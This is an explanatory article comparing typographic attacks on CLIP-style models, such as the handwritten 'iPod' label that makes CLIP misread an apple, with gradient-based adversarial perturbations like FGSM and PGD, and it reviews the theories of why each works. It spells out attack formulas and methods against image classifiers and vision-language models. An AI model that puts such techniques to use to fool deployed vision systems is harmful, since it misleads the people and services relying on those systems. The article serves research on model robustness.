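# Typographic attacks and gradient-based adversarial perturbations compared

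## The two attacks and the models they are used on

An adversarial attack on an image-recognition model is a deliberate change to a picture, or to the scene in front of the camera, that makes the model answer wrongly. Two such attacks work on the same models by very different means. A typographic attack puts a misleading word into the picture, and a model that has learned to read answers with the word instead of the object. A gradient-based perturbation changes a great many pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, in directions that the attacker computes from the model's own internals. Either way the outcome is a wrong label or a wrong description. (Using an image to get forbidden text out of a model is a different problem, with its own literature.)

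The gradient-based attack dates from 2013 and works on ordinary image classifiers. Typographic attacks appeared later, in 2021, because they work only on models that connect printed words with the things those words name. OpenAI discovered them and believed that no earlier system had shown the weakness.

### Zero-shot classification with CLIP

They found it in CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the similarity of two embeddings is the cosine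 of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

CLIP is trained to match images with their captions. For each batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs, the training program computes the similarity of every image to every caption and adjusts both networks so that the true pairs score higher and all other combinations score lower. Nobody labels objects or indicates which part of a picture matters. Radford and colleagues list reading text in images among the skills CLIP learned during training.

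A model trained this way can sort pictures into classes it was never trained to tell apart, so the procedure is called zero-shot classification.

1. The user writes each candidate label into a short caption. "A photo of a {label}." is a good default, and on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, it raised accuracy by 1.3% over the bare label.
2. The text encoder turns each caption into an embedding. These embeddings do not depend on the picture, so the user can compute them once and keep them.
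3. The image encoder turns the picture into an embedding.
4. For each label k, the program takes the cosine similarity sₖ between the two embeddings, multiplies it by a scale factor, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(100·sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(100·sⱼ)

5. The label with the highest probability is the answer.

CLIP learns the scale factor during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. With this procedure and averaging over many caption templates, their best model classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that conventional classifiers train on.

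The factor of 100 matters a good deal for attacks because it means a CLIP-style model can be highly confident on the basis of a very small difference in angle. For example, if there are two candidate labels and the embedding of a dog photo has a similarity of 0.25 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.22 to "a photo of a cat", the scaled scores are 25 and 22. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, and exp(3) is about 20, so the odds are 20 to 1 and "dog" gets about 95%. If the two similarities were swapped, "dog" would get 5%. A similarity gap of 0.01 would give the leading label 73%, and a gap of 0.05 would give it more than 99%.

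The distance the image embedding must move to close the gap of 0.03 depends on how close together the two caption embeddings are. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, turning the image embedding by a little under four degrees in the right direction is enough. The attacker does not change the caption embeddings. The picture can still score highly as a dog, since another label only has to score slightly higher. The model always chooses its answer from the list of candidates, so it can only label a picture "iPod" if the user has put "iPod" on the list.

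### Large vision-language models

Chat assistants that accept pictures have no such list. A large vision-language model is a language model that takes images through a vision encoder and answers in free text. Many of these models use a vision encoder from CLIP or a close relative. LLaVA, a widely used open model, uses CLIP's image encoder without its text encoder. It takes a separate vector for each small patch of the image instead of one embedding for the whole image. A small additional network converts the patch vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the user's question.

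The language model receives the encoder's output rather than the pixels. If an attack distorts that output, the language model has to work from the distorted version, though it can use its general knowledge and the wording of the question to interpret it. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* gives CLIP and LLaVA as examples of models that learn unintended associations from loosely curated web data, and lists the typographic attack as one way to exploit those associations.

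Success is also harder to define for models that write descriptions. When a model chooses from a list of labels, the attack has worked if the top label is wrong. If a piece of paper with "iPod" on it is stuck to an apple, a description that mentions the paper and its text is correct, but the attack has worked if the description calls the apple an iPod.

### Gradient-based perturbations

During training, a program computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network's prediction is. It also computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker can then use the result to alter the image in a way that makes the prediction worse.

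Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the attack and called the altered images "adversarial examples". Given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong target label l, they looked for the change r with the smallest length ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the target label. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that runs on gradients, and searched for a weight at which the classifier gave the target label. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

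Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show that the direction of a change can matter more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that range from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes of about 0.06 in computed directions reduced its accuracy to zero.

Later work mostly fixes a limit on the size of the change instead, and looks for the most damaging change within that limit. The limit, ε, is a norm bound, and there are three common ways to measure the size of the change. The change, δ, is the list of differences between the altered and original pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. In the table below, the first example raises every value by 1/255. The second adds a black word to a white background, which changes 7% of the values from 1 to 0.

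| Norm | In words | In symbols | Every value up by 1/255 | Black word on white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest change to any single value | maxᵢ ∣δᵢ∣ | 0.004 | 1 |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line distance | √(Σᵢ δᵢ²) | about 1.5 | about 103 |
| L0 | number of values changed at all | count of i with δᵢ ≠ 0 | 150,528 | about 10,500 |

Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on the measure. The written word is as large as a change can be under L∞, which measures the largest change to any pixel, but much smaller than the gradient-based perturbation under L0, which counts the pixels changed. Researchers studying gradient-based attacks have mostly used measures under which writing on a picture is not a small change.

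Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest attack under an L∞ bound, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ is the model's weights, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction increases the loss. In their best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can represent. This changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. On MNIST they used ε = 0.25 and raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A change of that size is visible, but they defended it on the ground that people can still read the digits easily. The norm bound there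 is therefore a proxy for leaving the correct label unchanged, not for being invisible.

One step is crude, since the slopes change as the image changes. The standard method today is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives the update in this form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

- xₜ is the image after t steps, starting from the original x or from a random point close to it.
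- ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) is the gradient of the loss at the current image, which the attacker computes afresh at every step.
- α is the step size, usually well below ε.
- Π is the projection. It moves the result back to the nearest image that the bound permits. For an L∞ bound this just means clipping each value to within ε of where it started.

On a 0-to-255 scale with ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 100 reaches 108 after four steps if the slope stays positive. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of a single step with α equal to ε.

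This version makes the correct answer less likely without controlling which answer replaces it. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label. The procedure needs no special changes to work on CLIP, because the probability in step 4 of zero-shot classification is a smooth function of the image embedding, which is a function of the pixels, and the gradient can be computed through both.

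### Typographic attacks

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) came to typographic attacks while studying what individual units inside CLIP respond to. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, they report finding "multimodal neurons", units that respond to a thing, to drawings of it and to its written name. Alec Radford, who had developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read. He proposed attacking it with text, and Chelsea Voss ran the tests.

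In the demonstration that became famous, the researchers stuck a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the photograph as an iPod even though the apple was still visible. Gizmodo reported that the model was more confident in this wrong answer than it had been in the right answer without the label. OpenAI noted that, unlike earlier attacks that use specially computed stickers, this one needs only pen and paper.

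To measure how often the attack succeeds, Goh and colleagues also automated it. They printed the same text eight times over each picture, in the same style and at the same arbitrarily chosen positions. For one picture of a chihuahua, the top label changed from "Chihuahua" at 17.5% to "pizza" at 83.7% when the word "pizza" was printed over it. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, "trash" produced the label "waste container" 95.4% of the time while changing 7.6% of the pixels. "Shark" produced "great white shark" in 62.2% of cases, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5%, and a row of dollar signs produced "piggy bank" in 36.4%. They had searched for texts that work, so these rates are a poor guide to how well a random word would do. They measured the rates with a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's image features, without captions or the text encoder. The attack therefore already affects the output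 of the image encoder, which is the part of CLIP that large vision-language models reuse.

Researchers count an attack as an untargeted success if the model's top label is wrong, and as a targeted success if the top label is the word the attacker wrote. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), which tried 579 attack texts, reports both. Because the attacker writes a word other than the true label, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so rates from different papers are comparable only if they count the same kind of success.

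Goh and colleagues judged typographic attacks to be both weaker and stronger than earlier attacks on physical objects, such as a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier takes for a rifle from every angle. They are weaker because they only work on models with multimodal neurons, but stronger because anyone who knows about the weakness, even a six-year-old, can carry them out by hand, without a program or access to the model. Five years later, *Not What You Asked For* (2026) defines the attack in much the same way, as printed text in the physical scene that overrides the model's visual judgment, but studies it on household robots, using stickers.

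### Content, search method and size limit

"Typographic" refers to what the attacker adds, which is readable text, while "gradient-based" refers to how the attacker finds the change. A norm bound is a separate constraint that limits how large the change may be. In ordinary usage, a gradient-based perturbation is both found with gradients and kept small by a norm bound, while a typographic attack is a word that somebody thought of and wrote at whatever size was convenient. The type of content, the search method and the size limit can also be combined in other ways.

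An adversarial patch is a sticker whose pattern an attacker computes with gradients, as in PGD. It covers only part of the scene, but the attacker can change the pixels there by any amount. The patch is conspicuous, like the label on the apple, but it usually contains no words.

An attacker can also use a search to choose text. *Less is More* (2023) builds a test set by writing a wrong class name on each ImageNet picture. For a picture of class c, it uses the class that a CLIP model most often confuses with c on a small sample of pictures. If the model made no mistakes on c, it uses the class whose name has the text embedding closest to that of c. The resulting word is readable, but its choice depends on a model. Goh and colleagues similarly tried the ImageNet class names one by one and kept those that worked. They put the text in eight arbitrary positions, but an attacker could also search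 for the position where it does the most harm. An attacker could even write a word faintly enough to stay within a bound of 8/255, which would make the attack both typographic and norm-bounded. Experiments would be needed to tell whether a given model still responds to a word that faint.

Comparing PGD with a handwritten label varies the content, the search and the size limit all at once. One example is Fort's *Pixels still beat text*, a blog post from the week of the iPod demonstration. Fort pasted handwritten class names onto the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a ten-class test set, and gave them to CLIP. With the correct name on each picture, zero-shot accuracy on the 10,000 test images rose from 87.37% to 100%. With a wrong name, CLIP's prediction generally matched the text. He then applied a small pixel-level perturbation to pictures that already carried a handwritten name, and in his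 examples this changed the prediction to a third class, typically in fewer than 100 gradient steps. The handwritten name made no visible difference to how easy this was.

Fort concluded that pixels beat text, but he optimised his pixel changes against the exact model and picture being tested, sticker included, while his stickers simply spelled the class name. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference was due to using pixels rather than words. Two of his other results also weaken the conclusion. When he alternated the attacks on one picture, adding a truck sticker, then a perturbation towards "dog", then another truck sticker, the label tended to follow whichever came last. When he restricted the perturbation to the sticker's pixels, with the same budget per pixel, it often failed to flip the label. All these results come from selected examples, not measured rates, so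 they cannot settle which attack is stronger.

Fort also thought the sticker should not count as an adversarial attack in the traditional sense. He is right if the term requires a change that people cannot see, but the label on the apple qualifies if the term only requires a deliberate change that alters the model's answer and not the correct one.

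## Why small pixel changes alter a prediction

Even a plain linear classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples, because an image contains so many pixel values that tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the output. Early explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity in deep networks, or overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training set. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neither assumption was necessary, since linear classifiers have the same weakness.

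### The linear account

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

Suppose a positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "cat", and an attacker who wants a higher score may change each pixel value by at most ε. Adding a change δ gives

s(x + δ) = s(x) + Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ

The attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The product wᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, and it then equals ε|wᵢ|. So the best attack is δ = ε · sign(w), which raises the score by

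ε · Σᵢ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. With n weights of average absolute value m, the shift is εmn. It grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, even though no single pixel value changes by more than ε.

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If each value has a weight of size 0.01 in a linear score, changing one value by ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157, moves the score by only 0.00016. Changing every value by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by about 23.6.

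If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of n equal terms with random signs is typically about √n times the size of one term, and √150,528 is about 388, so the score typically shifts by 0.06. Both changes move every value by ε, so they are the same size under L∞, L2 and L0. But if the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, the computed change multiplies the odds by about 18 billion, while the random one typically changes them by about 6%.

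This is why the heavy random noise in the MNIST experiment of Szegedy and colleagues did less damage than faint computed changes. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the linear case, using a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. The perturbation was the pattern of signs of the weights, and it had no visible relation to 3s or 7s. They also found that training on random noise gave little protection. A network trained with noise of ±ε on every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the images they attacked with the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

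### Where the linear account falls short

Many deep networks are piecewise linear. They typically use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The network behaves as a single linear function until a unit's input crosses zero, which changes the slopes. The linear account therefore applies to these networks only if the slopes stay roughly the same between the original image and the altered one.

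In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the theory that small pixel changes alter predictions because networks behave linearly. They developed a method that finds every linear piece of a network along a straight line between two images, and applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using lines from test images to versions perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. These lines crossed many pieces, typically more than lines of the same length in random directions. On average, the gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250%. Networks trained to resist perturbations had up to five times fewer pieces, so they were more linear, which is hard to reconcile with the theory.

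Attack success rates also show the curvature. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, using 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and a perturbation bound of ε = 16/255. One full-sized step caused a wrong answer in 49.2% of cases, and ten smaller steps within the same bound did so in 99.6%. If the network were close to linear within the bound, the extra steps would have gained little.

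Many small contributions can still add up if an attacker recomputes the slopes at every step, as in PGD, and follows a bent path. The evidence rules out the stronger claim that one straight step based on one gradient describes how the network behaves nearby.

The linear account also does not explain why a network learns the weights it does. A linear classifier must respond to small changes in some direction, or it could not tell any two images apart. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network could in principle keep its output constant around each training image and change it farther away. Ordinary training does not produce such a network, and a later theory attributes this to the training data.

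### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks respond to small changes because faint patterns in ordinary photographs really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

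E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has applied the worst permitted change:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose every dog photograph had a fixed pattern of +1/255 and −1/255 added to its pixel values, and every cat photograph had the reverse pattern. Nobody would notice, but a linear classifier could detect the pattern reliably by adding up 150,528 small signals. An attacker could turn the dog pattern into the cat pattern by changing each value by 2/255. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over a pattern like this.

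To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another one.
3. They perturbed the image slightly so that the classifier gave the target label. The bound was 0.5 in L2, which on a CIFAR-10 image averages out at a little over two of the 255 steps per pixel value.
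4. They relabelled the image with the target class. To a person, the new training set looks wrongly labelled: a picture of a dog carries the label "frog".
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on this set and tested it on the original test images, with no perturbations and with the correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that groups its classes into a few broad ones.

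| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards random classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards classes fixed by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative because there the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer. If the rule labels dogs as "frog", a classifier that learned what dogs look like would call every dog in the test set a frog and score close to zero. The new classifier reached 43.7%, which it could only do by learning something from the perturbations that also occurs in unaltered photographs.

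So at least some perturbations contain patterns that predict the class of new images, and the sensitivity is not just a defect of one trained network. It is less clear why people do not use the same patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that either human eyesight is not sharp enough or people cannot make sense of fine detail spread across a whole image.

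### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of ordinary visible features. He trained a linear classifier on only ten robust features, meaning features that provably withstand small changes. With the random-target images, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with a total of 63.3%, so robust features explain a good part of that result. (Goh gives the total as 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet figure instead.) With the fixed-rule images, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so robust features do not explain the 43.7% result.

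Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from mislabelled images even without adversarial perturbations. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, each with the wrong label the network had given it. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of real handwritten digits. Wallace concluded that the labels contain information about the first model, so the second partly copies it.

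In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that copying useful features is what their theory describes. If the first model associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label other green pictures "frog", and a second model can learn the association from them. This is a fair answer, but it concedes that the copied feature may be one people can see, such as a green background. Learning from wrong labels therefore does not by itself show that the second model learned a pattern people cannot see. The experiment depends on the perturbations being small to show that.

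A third objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built perturbations that fool one network f while ten other networks fⱼ, trained on the same data from different random starting points, keep giving the correct answer. To do this he replaced the usual loss with

L(f, x′, t) + averageⱼ L(fⱼ, x′, y)

where t is the target label and y the correct one. At ε = 8/255 these perturbations fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time. When Nakkiran relabelled the images by a fixed rule and trained a new network on them, it got only 2.5% of clean test images right. It had learned the visible content with the shifted labels. With ordinary PGD perturbations at the same bound, the new network got 23.7% right. That is also well below 43.7%, so the size of the effect depends on how one makes the perturbations.

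Nakkiran also constructed a task that should offer no subtle patterns to exploit. Classifiers had to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. A deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early produced a robust network, so the weakness here came from overfitting, one of the causes Goodfellow and colleagues had considered unnecessary.

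Engstrom and colleagues accepted these examples. They replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing defects from models would therefore not be enough. Nakkiran's separate objection is harder to dismiss. He considers their definition of a non-robust feature empty because every data distribution has such features under it, so their experiment supports their claim better than the definition does.

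### Revisions since 2025

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues tried to measure how often each explanation applies. For every network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting points. They scored each perturbation by how much it changes the average output of the four, compared with replacing the image with a real one from the target class. They count a perturbation as using features of the data if its score is near 1, meaning it changes the output about as much as the real image would, and as a bug if its score is near 0, meaning the output hardly changes.

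On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of the successful attacks on ordinary networks exploited bugs when the bound was very small, but most used features once the bound exceeded a certain size. A second test supports this distinction. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes left 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples at ε = 16/255 with their wrong label, but returned 85.7% of the Nakkiran-style examples to the correct one. Crawford and colleagues regard the two types as ends of a continuum. Their score relies on the assumption that whatever several networks share comes from the data, but networks of the same design could also share a defect.

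Later results also weaken a companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who rebuilt the training images to keep only the patterns that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some resistance to attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this at ε = 8/255, the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features, and accuracy under attack was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training itself.

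Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different account based on superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions for different features then have to overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If a thousand features each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.02 raises "dog" by 1. As in the linear account, many small changes add up, but here they are changes to features inside the network instead of pixels.

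Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether such training reduces superposition, because nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a real network. As an indirect sign of superposition, they used the error of a second network trained to break ResNet18's activity down into separate features. This error was lower for robustly trained versions, as they had predicted. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two theories by proposing that adversarial training drops non-robust features because an attacker can raise the loss sharply by flipping them, and because they interfere with other features.

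The theories predict different effects from added capacity. If overlap is the main cause, a network with enough capacity for every feature should be much harder to fool. But if the cause is that faint patterns really do predict the label, a network with more capacity would still benefit from using them.

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers trained on labelled images, and it may not all apply to CLIP. *Natural Jammers* (2026), which finds that non-robust features can mislead ordinary classifiers even on unaltered photographs, cites a 2023 argument that such features are useful only under supervised training. CLIP learned from captions, a looser kind of supervision, so it is unclear whether that argument covers it. Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* offers some direct evidence. Fort perturbed a picture of an airplane until CLIP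 labelled it "frog", then replaced the candidate labels with synonyms, and CLIP chose "toad". Longer descriptions also worked, though less often. Fort took this to mean that, to CLIP, the picture resembles the broad concept of a frog. But "frog" and "toad" probably have similar text embeddings, so an image embedding pushed towards one would end up near the other anyway. A version of the relabelling experiment on CLIP would be a better test.

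### Measuring both attacks with the same norms

All these accounts concern changes that a norm bound keeps small. Such a perturbation could change every value in an image of the same size by the full ε = 4/255. By comparison, a written word, such as one in mid-grey letters on a white wall, might cover 7% of the pixels and change each value there by 0.5.

| Measure | Perturbation | Text | Larger change |
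|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, largest single change | 0.0157 | 0.5 | text, 32 times |
| L2, straight-line distance | 6.1 | 51 | text, 8 times |
| L1, sum of all changes | 2,361 | 5,268 | text, 2.2 times |
| L0, number of values changed | 150,528 | 10,537 | perturbation, 14 times |

The perturbation has an L2 size of ε√n, or 0.0157 × 388 ≈ 6.1, the largest possible within this bound. The text has an L2 size of 0.5 × √10,537 ≈ 51.3.

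A bound loose enough to allow the text would be of little use, because it would also allow changes after which the original label may no longer be right. An L∞ bound of 0.5 would let an attacker turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle, since pixel values run from 0 to 1 and none is more than 0.5 from the middle. An L2 bound of 51 would let an attacker grey out over a quarter of a typical photograph. An L0 bound of 10,537 values would allow a black square of 59 by 59 pixels, which could hide the object if it is small. No single norm therefore ranks the two attacks sensibly. Engstrom and colleagues describe norm-bounded changes as a very small subset of those that models should withstand.

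The norms do not predict the effect on the model either. In the linear classifier with weights of size 0.01, the computed perturbation moved the score by 23.6. The text has an L2 norm eight times larger, but if the signs of the weights are unrelated to the shapes of the letters, it typically moves the score by only about 0.5 (0.5 × 0.01 × √10,537). If the linear account were the whole explanation, a word chosen without reference to the weights should make little difference, so the success of the "iPod" label needs a different explanation.

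## Why a written word alters a prediction

CLIP represents a written word partly with the same features it uses for photographs of the thing the word names, so the "iPod" label on the apple counts as evidence for an iPod. Training only on labelled photographs does little to teach a classifier that link, so its response to the letters is mostly an incidental effect of their shapes.

### Text-image invariance

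Text-image invariance is a model's tendency to give a written word and a picture of the thing it names similar embeddings. Let f be the image encoder, P(X) a photograph of X, and W(X) a picture that shows only the written word for X. Perfect invariance would mean that f(W(X)) = f(P(X)). Even two photographs of the same cat get different embeddings, though, so a weaker condition is more useful:

cos(f(W(X)), f(P(X))) > cos(f(W(X)), f(P(Y))) for any other thing Y

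The embedding of the printed word "cat" should be closer to the embedding of a cat photo than to that of a dog photo.

Suppose someone adds the word for X to a picture x, and the embedding of the result is a weighted mix of the embeddings of the two parts:

f(x with the word) ∝ (1 − λ) · f(x) + λ · f(W(X))

Here λ is the word's share of the mix. Real encoders are not this simple, but the formula shows how little the word has to contribute. The dog photograph in the earlier example had a similarity of 0.25 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.22 to "a photo of a cat". Suppose the word "cat" on a blank background has a similarity of 0.22 to the first caption and 0.30 to the second. Before CLIP rescales the mix to length one, the lead of "dog" over "cat" is

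0.03(1 − λ) − 0.08λ = 0.03 − 0.11λ

This turns negative once λ exceeds 0.27, when the dog still makes up almost three quarters of the mix. At λ = 0.5 the lead is −0.025, which CLIP's scale factor of 100 turns into odds of at least 12 to 1 for "cat". (Rescaling can only widen the gap.)

Both attacks push the image embedding towards a wrong caption. A gradient-based attacker has to compute the direction of the push, but a typographic attacker can just write a word, because the model learned to associate that word with a direction during training.

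### Multimodal neurons

The best-known evidence of a link between written words and images of what they name is the multimodal neurons that Goh and colleagues found in CLIP. They mainly studied RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder, and checked which photographs, drawings and printed English words most strongly activated units near the end of the encoder. Neuron 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$". A "Spider-Man" neuron responds to pictures of spiders, the printed word "spider" and the comic-book hero. By contrast, a person detector in Inception v1, an older network trained on labelled photographs, responds to faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

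The way CLIP computes its scores explains how such a neuron can turn a word into a wrong label. Goh and colleagues approximate the score of a caption as a weighted sum over neurons. Leaving out the scaling to length one, it is

s ≈ Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the activity of neuron i for the picture and vᵢ is a weight that depends only on the caption. If the finance neuron has a large positive weight for "piggy bank", its activity raises that score by the same amount whether a china pig or a row of dollar signs caused it. A single neuron can matter a good deal. When Goh and colleagues fitted an ImageNet classifier that used about three neurons per class, the correct class was among its top five answers 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

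This link may partly reflect matched spelling rather than meaning, but spelling cannot explain all of it. If the label on the apple and one of the candidate captions both contain the word "iPod", a model could match the spelling without connecting either to the device. But the strings "$$$" and "meow" often produced the labels "piggy bank" and "Siamese cat", which do not contain them. Goh and colleagues also got these results with a linear classifier instead of captions, so there was no spelling to match. Such a classifier learns which CLIP features photographs of pizza have in common, and the printed word "pizza" can only trigger it by activating some of those features. Some ImageNet photographs contain printed words, which weakens this argument for packaged products but hardly affects it for cats.

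Spelling still plays a part. Goh and colleagues rendered single words as images, recorded the neurons' activity, and looked for the words that produced the most similar activity. For "Jesus", these included "Christ", "God" and "Bible", which are related in meaning. For "France", they included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis". One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters. In *Less is More*, the word "goose" on a picture of a duck could make CLIP choose "goase", a non-word with similar spelling.

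### How training creates the link

Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture. One caption in a widely used training set reads "Everton Mints 150g Jar", and those words are legible in the image. An image encoder that can read them can match the image to its caption during training without recognising a jar. In other pairs, the word "jar" accompanies a photograph of a jar with no writing on it. The text encoder processes the word the same way each time, so training pulls both kinds of picture towards captions that contain "jar".

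Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how common this is in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs. They ran text-recognition software on every image and computed, for each pair, the share of caption words that also appear in the image:

r = (number of different words in both caption and image) / (number of different words in the caption)

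They call a caption with r above zero a parrot caption. Of the 1.99 billion images, 54.6% contained text, and in 61% of those the caption repeated at least one word exactly. The introduction to an early version of the paper gives the second figure as over 90%, but the paper's own counts do not support that. Across the whole collection, 15.4% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30.5% if near matches are included to allow for misread letters. The repeated text came from posters, book covers, advertisements and slides.

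These figures cannot fully explain why OpenAI's original CLIP learned to read, because OpenAI trained it on a different collection. LAION-2B's creators used that CLIP model as a filter, dropping every image-caption pair with a similarity below 0.28. If CLIP already gave high scores to captions that repeat visible words, the filter would have kept more of them, making the collection partly a result of CLIP's ability to read. LAION-2B does provide direct evidence about OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on it. When Lin and colleagues tested both models on common words and phrases printed on blank backgrounds, OpenCLIP had the stronger bias towards text.

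Lin and colleagues tested whether the original CLIP favours such pairs by erasing text from the images and filling in the gaps from their surroundings. As a control, they erased areas whose shape and position matched text in other images.

| Version of the image | Average similarity to its caption |
|---|---|
| No text in the original | 0.322 |
| Text left in place | 0.336 |
| All text erased | 0.297 |
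| Control for erasing all text | 0.326 |
| Only words shared with the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Control for erasing shared words | 0.334 |

Erasing only the shared words lowered the similarity by 0.035 more than the control did. With a scale factor of 100, a drop that large divides the odds of the correct caption against any rival by about 32, if the rival's score stays the same. The effect varied between images, and some matched their captions better without the text. Larger text did not usually produce a higher score, and small text could dominate the score.

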